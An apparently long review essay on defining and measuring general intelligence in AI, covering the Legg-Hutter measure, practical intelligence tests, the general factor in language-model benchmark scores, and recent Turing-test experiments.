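Legg and Hutter knew that an agent's score depends on the choice of universal computer. One universal computer can imitate another using a translation program, so changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to the complexity of any task. Those extra bits hardly matter when compressing a huge file, but each one halves a task's weight, so even a 20-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter still expected the choice between two simple computers to have only a minor effect on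 the scores of highly intelligent agents.

Hutter later helped to prove how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). One proof constructs an environment in which the first action AIXI takes leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and every other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. If a reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Another proof shows that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

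The choice of machine matters much less for plain prediction, because new data keep correcting a bad start and the choice changes the total number of errors only by a constant. But an agent may never collect the data that would correct it. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from a routine leads to hell. It keeps to the routine as long as that brings some reward, so it never finds out that it was wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that designers can reduce the problem by making the agent explore more. This would improve the agent, but scoring it still requires choosing a reference machine.

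The earlier reply to the vagueness argument used a worked example in which System C needed no task weights, because it beat both of its rivals on every task. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent can beat another in this way when the list of tasks includes every computable environment, because for any agent, some environments reward exactly what it does and punish every departure from it.

The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt rated machines by how easily they could imitate each other, but the calculation did not converge. Researchers could require a short program for translating between the reference machine and an ordinary computer, but they would then have to choose the ordinary computer. The 2015 result therefore leaves open how often rankings would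 change between two everyday programming languages. It does show that the formula cannot produce a ranking until somebody chooses a reference machine, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to choose.

### Turning the formula into a test

Nobody can check the ranking of real systems exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. To know that a program is the shortest, a tester would have to rule out every shorter candidate, but has no general way to tell whether a candidate that is still running will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value, but the tester never knows how close they are.

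Legg and Hutter argued that a definition does not have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody can check for all of them. Tests for randomness look for a limited number of regularities, so a sequence that passes may still contain one they missed. This analogy is a good defence of universal intelligence as a concept, but a research target also needs a way to measure progress.

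The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already built a practical test, the C-Test, in the late 1990s. It consists of letter sequences with a calculated complexity. An easy one is a, d, g, j, which has a complexity of 9 and is followed by m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which has a complexity of 12. The next letter is g, because the sequence alternates between letters going backwards from a and every second letter going forwards. The C-Test uses a version of complexity that also takes a program's running time into account, which makes it computable. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than the others, so the choice of reference machine matters less. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the person or program taking the test only watches a sequence and never acts on anything.

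In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test that requires the agent to act. The test begins with very simple environments and moves to more complex ones when the agent does well, or back to simpler ones when it does badly. The tester can stop at any time and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test has run. The test uses a computable measure of complexity and leaves out environments in which the agent's actions make no difference. It also balances the rewards so that an agent acting at random should average zero.

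Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2011 on people and on Q-learning, a standard, fairly basic learning algorithm. The two got similar scores. Nobody believes Q-learning is as intelligent as people, so the test, a short series of simple artificial environments, must have missed most of what people can do. People bring language and years of experience to most problems, and the test gave them little chance to use either.

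### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the dependence on task weights is a mathematical fact about any definition of AGI. In the paper's definition, an agent counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way to score performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The agent must then meet nine requirements, including breadth (it succeeds on most tasks), transfer (practice on some tasks helps with others) and robustness (small changes to the tasks rarely hurt it much). The main theorems rest on quite different assumptions:

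| Result | What the proof assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Generality is relative | The agent does better on one task than on another | With suitable pass marks, it passes if the first task has all the weight and fails if the second does |
| Generality is fragile | The agent fails at least one possible task | It loses its breadth if enough weight moves to that task |
| Transfer has limits | Practice tasks and new tasks come independently from the same distribution | The average gap between practice scores and scores on new tasks has an upper limit |
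| No AGI for all distributions | The list of tasks is finite and any weights are allowed | The only average guaranteed under all weights is the agent's score on its worst task |
| No universal robustness | Some change to the tasks lowers the agent's score on some of them | A guarantee that allows no exceptions fails |
| No perfect certification | The agents can be any computer programs, and some qualify while others don't | No program can sort all of them correctly |

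Several of these results are weaker than the paper's summary of them. According to the abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status. Suppose an agent can fail 10 per cent of the tasks and still count as broad, and it currently fails none. If 1 per cent of the weight moves to a task it can't do, its failure rate rises to 1 per cent, still well within the limit. Majumdar's proof requires moving more than 10 per cent, so a tiny change is enough only for an agent that is already at the limit.

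The robustness theorem has a similar problem. It is supposed to cover guarantees that allow some exceptions, but the proof works only for guarantees that allow none. For example, a guarantee that covers 95 per cent of tasks still holds if a change makes 1 per cent of them harder.

The inequality in the transfer theorem implies that the less an agent's training depends on its particular practice tasks, the better its practice score predicts its score on new ones. This contradicts Majumdar's conclusion that practice gains are an unreliable guide in this case, and it is more encouraging for general learners than the paper suggests.

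The certification result uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem applies to programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. A tester can find out whether a program answers a question correctly within a minute by running it for a minute. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every agent, so engineers can still prove things about a particular one.

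The first theorem is sound, but it covers only extreme cases, since hardly anyone would call an agent general because it passed a test with one task. The rest of the argument makes the same point as the vagueness argument, but usefully adds that a claim of generality should also state the resources the system may use. Majumdar goes further and calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors", but this applies at most to forecasts that don't state the tasks. For example, a prediction that machines will outperform people at most paid work by 2035 refers to a roughly specified set of tasks.

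### Whether people are general

Many definitions of AGI avoid the infinite list of tasks by using people as the example of a general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, reply that people are not general either. In their view, evolution made humans very good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and recognising objects, and people think of themselves as general because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but a programmer can write a stronger player without much difficulty, so they conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than people.

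Hassabis and the entrepreneur Elon Musk objected to this view in 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment. Hassabis and Musk claimed only that the human brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, much as a universal computer can run any program.

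Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain were roughly equivalent to a universal computer, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

They are right that limits matter. With unlimited time, a program that tries every possible solution would solve a great many problems, and Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that this might not take much intelligence. Being able to learn something eventually is not very useful if it can take a billion years.

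But the "tiny sliver" comes from counting every possible problem equally. Twenty yes-or-no questions can be answered in about a million ways, so the number of rules that turn those answers into a single yes or no is 2 multiplied by itself about a million times. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, and the only way to learn one is to memorise about a million separate results. Any finite system, human or artificial, can handle only a tiny share of so many rules, so the argument can't show that people are more specialised than anything else.

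The chess example also concerns how well people do a task rather than how many tasks they can learn, which is what generality concerns. Humans did not evolve to play chess, yet Carlsen learned it. Echolocation supports Goldfeder and colleagues' argument better because most people never acquire it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject definitions of AGI that cover everything computable, including Legg and Hutter's. They restate it in terms of energy. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This is a different argument from the theorem, which doesn't involve energy and implies that specialised and general systems perform equally well on average across all possible tasks. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one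 task doesn't help with any other, but learning to read helps with law, cookery and chemistry.

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require equal effort on every task, because it gives very complex environments so little weight. Leike and Hutter proved, for a version of the measure that gives less weight to distant rewards, that ordinary computable agents can come as close as you like to AIXI's score. One way is to store AIXI's first moves in a table. A high score is therefore possible in principle with finite resources, but the result doesn't help engineers, because the table would be absurdly large and nobody knows how to fill it in.

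### Learning in a structured world

The no-free-lunch theorem describes a world in which you can't use the past to predict the future. If all answer keys are equally likely, a thousand zeros in a row are no reason to expect another. Neither people nor machines could learn anything in such a world.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives good evidence that real datasets differ from the data the theorem assumes. Almost all data chosen uniformly at random are impossible to compress by much. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets are highly compressible because they contain regularities, which a program can learn. The paper also finds that modern neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. Even in convolutional networks, which were designed for images, this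 bias helps with tables of data from quite different fields.

This is the kind of evidence Wolpert asks for, because it connects a feature of the world with a feature of the learning method. It doesn't prove that simple patterns will continue. He argues that every mathematical defence of Occam's razor relies on an assumption, sometimes well hidden, about which problems are likely. But scientists make a similar assumption whenever they test a theory on new data, and Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist preferring the program with the most errors.

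Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) question another part of the theorem's setting. The theorem treats a learning method as receiving only data, so any preference for some patterns over others has to be part of the method. They argue that many standard methods also take a model as input, which is a set of assumptions that the user chooses for each application. A doctor and an astronomer can use the same method with different models. The method may then be good in the sense that it makes the best of whatever model it gets, even if no single set of assumptions suits every problem.

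The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats all others without assumptions about the world, but it still allows a single system that learns nearly everything people would want it to learn, because those problems come from one world and share many of its regularities.

However, the regularities of the world can't supply all the task weights. They help determine how likely a problem is and how easily a system can learn it, but they don't determine how much it matters. There are far more emails to filter for spam than tumours to find on hospital scans, but somebody still has to decide how many misfiled emails are as bad as one missed tumour.

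## The general factor in test scores, in people and in language models

Task weights matter less if the abilities people care about are correlated. Psychologists have tested for this correlation in people for more than a century, and in the past few years researchers have applied the same methods to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### How to extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between all the tests the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation between people's scores is about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman proposed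 that a single hidden quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained this pattern.

A common way to summarise such scores in one dimension is to calculate their first principal component:

1. Rescale every test so that its average is 0 and its variance, which measures how widely the scores spread, is 1.
2. Give each test a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and add up each test-taker's weighted scores.
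3. Choose the weights that spread these totals as widely as possible. The totals are the first principal component.
4. Divide the variance of the totals by the number of tests. The result is the component's share of all the variation in the scores.

Suppose there are K tests and every pair correlates at r. Equal weights then spread the totals most widely, and the share is:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If eight tests all correlate with one another at 0.82, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 7 × 0.82) / 8, or 84 per cent, of the variance in standardised scores. Using few tests inflates this share, because even completely unrelated tests give 12.5 per cent if there are eight of them and 25 per cent if there are four. With a very large number of tests, the share is close to the average correlation. The 84 per cent is therefore the average correlation expressed in another form and should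 not be counted as further evidence.

Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, which models only the variation that the tests share. Some researchers report the general factor's share of the total variation, while others report its share of the common variation, which is larger.

In people, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores, according to a review by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). General factors from independently built sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and they also predict job performance, education and health.

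But a general factor describes how test-takers differ, and a strong one doesn't mean that any of them is clever. If fifty pocket calculators, some with failing batteries, were tested on addition, subtraction and division, their scores would show a very strong general factor. For the same reason, Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed in 2024 that AGI should refer to positive correlations among an AI system's abilities, at whatever level, rather than to human-level performance. By that definition, a population of quite weak language models could already have AGI.

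### What might cause the correlations in people

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists suggested that it was the speed or efficiency of the brain, or a particular network within it. In all of these accounts, people have one underlying capacity that every test draws on.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that correlations between test scores could arise without a general mental capacity. If the mind contained 100 small, independent processes and each test used a random half of them, two tests would share about 25 of their 50 processes. Their scores would then have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5, which is roughly the figure found in people. Process overlap theory is a more recent account along these lines.

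Abilities could also reinforce each other as a child grows up, a process psychologists call mutualism. Reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, so a child with a small early lead in one may end up ahead in both.

All three accounts predict positive correlations, so the correlations can't show which is right. The accounts differ in what they predict an intervention would do. If there is one capacity, improving it should help with every test at once. On Thomson's account, training a process helps only with the tests that use it, and under mutualism the benefit of extra reading lessons would take time to spread to other abilities. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern whose existence hardly anyone disputes, from psychological *g*, a cause of that pattern.

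### The first large study of language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated language models as test-takers. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing near-copies, since dozens of versions of one model would have inflated the correlations between test scores. The twelve tests covered mathematics, reading, common-sense reasoning and specialised knowledge such as medicine and law.

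Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the figure for people. The general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, but a model with four didn't fit, and they found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer without getting tired, and longer tests contain less random error, which raises the correlations between them. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability, and scores on similar tests correlate more strongly. Even so, people's scores on purely verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

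The two researchers named their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid calling it intelligence. They leaned towards interpreting it as achievement, or skill gained by studying the material, but left the question open. Their reason was that a test of intelligence needs novel problems, and nobody could be sure that these were new to the models. A correlation can't show whether the factor is achievement or intelligence, since a student who has read every textbook and a student who can work things out from scratch may both do well in every exam.

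### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer asked whether the general factor had changed as the technology changed. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. He reports that 42 per cent of the possible scores were available, though his count of 246 out of 546 is 45 per cent. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare, and all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

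He then grouped the models by period and repeated the calculation within each group. The four-benchmark version covers general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, and the five-benchmark version adds graduate-level science.

| Period | Share on four benchmarks | Share on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
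| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | not calculated |

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, arrived in the last period. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer's explanation for the whole pattern is that laboratories first took the same approach, training larger models on more text, and then began to specialise.

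The fall to 64 per cent is the most striking result in the table and the least reliable. Krakauer shuffled his data to see what chance alone would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, shuffled scores reach 64 per cent about one time in twenty. With only four models, the check is impossible. He says this result is only descriptive.

The fall from 92 to 77 per cent on five benchmarks is better supported, with seven models in each period. Both figures are clearly higher than shuffled data would give, but that comparison doesn't test whether the difference between them is real. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods. When most models get nearly every arithmetic question right, the few remaining differences are largely luck, and correlations weaken even if the models haven't specialised. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a single pool, the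 share on four benchmarks fell only from a peak of 95.5 per cent to 93.3.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he takes this as a sign that models trade one ability against another. Much of the negative correlation follows from the subtraction itself. His general factor is close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five equally variable tests, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25. The differences between pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming,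 at 0.53.

### Time, size and shared training

Unlike people who take an intelligence test, language models are not largely independent of one another. For at least three reasons, their scores might correlate even without a common ability.

The simplest explanation for the correlation between language models' scores on different tests is that later models are better at everything. Suppose the models of one year average 20 on both mathematics and law, and those of a later year average 80 on both. Within each year, scores vary by about 10 points either way, and scores on the two subjects are uncorrelated. Across both years combined, the correlation is 0.9. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

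Krakauer controlled for this by subtracting the score predicted from each model's release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations stayed positive, so release date explains some of the factor but not most of it.

A larger and more recent study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), gives a less certain answer. It used the scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026, with complete results on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. The first principal component accounted for 79 per cent of the total variation, and release date predicted about half of the differences between models on the general factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from a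 small rise to a fall of 33 points. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per setting, the estimated fall was 24 points.

The adjusted figure may not be the right one. If developers have been raising a single shared ability year after year, subtracting the trend removes part of that ability from the measurement. Zhu acknowledges this, and treats the adjustment as a way to ask what the benchmarks measure beyond the date.

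Size raises a similar problem. Ilić and Gignac found that their factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at 19 sets of reasoning puzzles and subtracted the score that each model's size predicted. The average correlation between the sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. His standard analysis had produced one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the common variation, which he regards as largely a stand-in for size. He proposes an alternative analysis that accounts for size and puts the scores on an S-shaped scale, which gives two factors with 41 and 36 per cent. The change of scale explains most of the difference, because a version that used the new scale but left size out gave 41 and 37 per cent.

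Shared training is the hardest of these problems to correct for. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so two models may both answer some law and chemistry questions correctly because they were trained on the same websites. Laboratories also try to raise their models' scores on all the benchmarks they know customers and rivals will look at, whereas nobody designs people to do well on an intelligence test. Researchers can't correct for these influences as they can for a release date, because the training data of leading models are mostly secret.

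### How many factors are there?

Most recent studies find one strong factor, but the number depends on the tests and on the rule for counting factors. Zhu cites a 2023 analysis by Ryan Burnell and co-authors, who found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and one by Aviya Maimon and co-authors, who found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Maimon and co-authors used a fairly permissive rule. Under a stricter rule, parallel analysis, a factor counts only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would produce, and Zhu's data has one factor by that rule.

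Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work, the plain average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, and a second or third adds a little. The advantage of using three factors reversed under another family of prediction methods, though those methods fitted the data less well.

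The choice of tests can matter more than the statistics. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. But one of the tests, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with that average when the models saw the puzzles as images. That figure comes from at most ten models, so it could easily change, but it suggests that the single factor is strong partly because so many standard benchmarks consist of text.

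*BenchMIRT*, published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in September 2026, analyzes individual questions. It uses item response theory, an exam-scoring method like the one behind Epoch AI's index, to estimate each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Ai2 used a version that allows a question to depend on several abilities at once, and applied it to 100 openly available models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without information about what any benchmark was for, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

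Some benchmarks had unexpected correlations. One that developers use to check for social stereotypes correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety, because its questions require the model to keep track of who did what. Another, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking and gives models higher scores for knowing less, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. If it rewarded correct answers instead, it would be an ordinary knowledge test, so even the positive manifold depends on which answers people decide to count as good.

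Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety collection, so it is unsurprising that safety emerged as a dimension. Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks might have produced other dimensions. The models date from March 2025 or earlier. The familiar result still held within reasoning, where all six benchmarks correlated with the one general dimension, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.97.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor or component |
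|---|---|---|---|
| People, many studies | – | – | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |

### A fair summary without a lever

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. On this evidence, "smarter" is a reasonable one-word description of how language models have differed so far. A model that is far ahead of another in mathematics is probably also better at programming. This prediction is less reliable for models released in the same month, because general progress over time no longer separates them and their particular strengths account for more of the difference.

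A laboratory also needs a research target to give it some idea of what to change, and the first component doesn't. It is a weighted average of test scores, so a developer can raise it by improving the score on any test. If the weights are nearly equal, as in Krakauer's data, an improvement in programming raises the component about as much as an equal improvement in arithmetic, whether or not anything else gets better. The weights also depend on how strongly each test correlates with the others, so nine mathematics tests and one cookery test would mostly produce a mathematics factor.

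Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them only because customers want them all and developers pay for the work. For example, if a company had ten teams that each improved one skill by a similar amount every year, its successive models would show an almost perfect general factor even if no team's work helped another's.

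In Epoch AI's own collection of benchmarks, the first component accounts for about half of the variation. Models scored high on a second, much weaker component if they were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" of the title. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world, though the component only just stood out from random noise. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is also evidence for that world, though such training might carry over to other work.

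The history of language models also contains good evidence for the deep world. Training on ordinary web text, with no particular task in mind, produced models that beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Making models bigger also improved their performance across tasks. When Google trained versions of its PaLM 2 model with between 3.9 and 16.1 billion parameters, performance on a set of 27 tests rose with size, though unevenly. Size was therefore a lever, but researchers found it by changing the size of a model, and they could not have learned from a table of correlations between finished models whether size was the cause. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the gains were steep up to about 10 billion parameters and much slower after that.

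Researchers could distinguish a deep world from a contingent one by improving a model at one thing and measuring it on something its developers never worked on. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model has seen, so they can't be sure which benchmarks would be unusual for it. In a deep world, work on the shared ability returns many times what it costs, whereas in a contingent one, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

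## Imitation and everyday-task tests: from Turing's game to the coffee test

The scores behind the general factor come from fixed lists of questions chosen by the test writers. An older kind of test requires one convincing performance, such as holding a conversation or making a cup of coffee. This kind of test is appealing because an ordinary observer can see whether the machine has succeeded.

### Turing's imitation game

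In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He reasoned that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", it would have to be found by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

In the first version of Turing's game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man pretends to be the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to decide which is which. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Most researchers now use a simpler version in which a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human, and the machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing. Either way, the game tests whether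 a machine can converse like a person on any subject.

People often quote a different pass mark, taken from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this prediction was separate from the criterion. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) says that the organisers of an event marking 60 years since Turing's death mistook the prediction for the criterion when they announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving. Turing became less optimistic, and said in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass.

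### The first passes

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, reported experiments they had first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

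Some of the language models received only a basic prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that follows fixed rules.

| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
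|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona did better than pass, since interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. They could tell ELIZA from a human most of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

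In a later experiment, Jones and Bergen made every game last 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model. A laboratory that used this rate to measure progress towards general intelligence would have recorded a large advance from a change of prompt alone. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is a good defence of the claim that the machines passed, but Jones and Bergen also acknowledge that the models couldn't easily seem human without instructions on how to do so.

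For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and asked it to suggest a prompt for its own persona. The prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, hesitates and forgets details. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They ran 36 games in Finnish in May 2026, expecting the model to fail because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

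The model passed because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from guessing. But with only 36 games, the results are also compatible with judges who are right about two times in three. GPT-4.5's win over real people is stronger evidence, because a small sample makes it harder to show that a machine wins more than half its games.

### Time, judges and the skill of seeming human

Temtsin and colleagues suspected that short games had made earlier tests too easy to pass. They removed the time limit and ran 37 games with a computer and 37 of Turing's original game, with a man and a woman. Interrogators correctly identified the computer in 36 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. They were right in only 16 of the games where a man pretended to be a woman, so the machine failed badly by Turing's standard, which compares the two versions.

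The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an older model prompted to answer in formal language. Either its age or the prompt could explain the result better than the extra time, since Temtsin and colleagues found that a game's length had no significant effect on accuracy. GPT-5 also passed in 15-minute games, and the Finnish sessions lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

The choice of judges made a clearer difference. With the persona, Llama fooled 65 per cent of the Prolific workers but only 45 per cent of the undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus life. In the online game "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. *Who are you?* reports that players guessed correctly in 60 per cent of the games against bots.

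Judges can also rely on the wrong clues. In the Finnish study, participants treated colloquial language as a sign of a human 23 times but were right only twice. They didn't expect a machine to write casual Finnish, so the model's casual style made it seem human. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that whether a model passes depends on its knowledge of a particular community, its prompt, the signs that community's members use to recognise each other, and what the judges know about AI.

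A machine's answers may differ from a human's even when people can't tell them apart. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 judges pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. The judges found GPT-5's answers harder to spot than GPT-4's, but still did better than chance. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92 per cent accuracy, and GPT-5 itself was a better judge than people were. The study tested single answers rather than conversations, but it shows that a machine can pass partly because of its judges' limitations.

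Results change again when the test uses speech. Turing had the players type so that their voices wouldn't help the interrogator. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, human judges were right 73 per cent of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45 per cent. The advantage that GPT-5 had with text therefore did not extend to these systems and recordings. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a group version in which 17 people and 19 language models talked together and judged each other. The participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

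A machine may have to hide what it can do to seem human. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a player to be human because that player didn't know something. The prompt that GPT-5.2 wrote for the Finnish test included the instruction "Your aim is not to appear intelligent or helpful", which is a strong example for critics who think that imitation is the wrong goal for AI research.

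Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

### French's seagull test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepted that any machine able to pass Turing's test would be intelligent, but objected that the test would reject almost every other kind of intelligence.

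French imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flying, so they decide to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. The test correctly excludes pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and perhaps seagulls from other islands. He argued that Turing's game similarly tests for "intelligence as practiced by a human being".

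His explanation is that human answers depend on subcognition, a network of unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly just after seeing "bread". An interrogator could measure such reaction times in a group of volunteers the day before the game, give both players the same task, and pick as the human the player whose times are closer to the volunteers' average.

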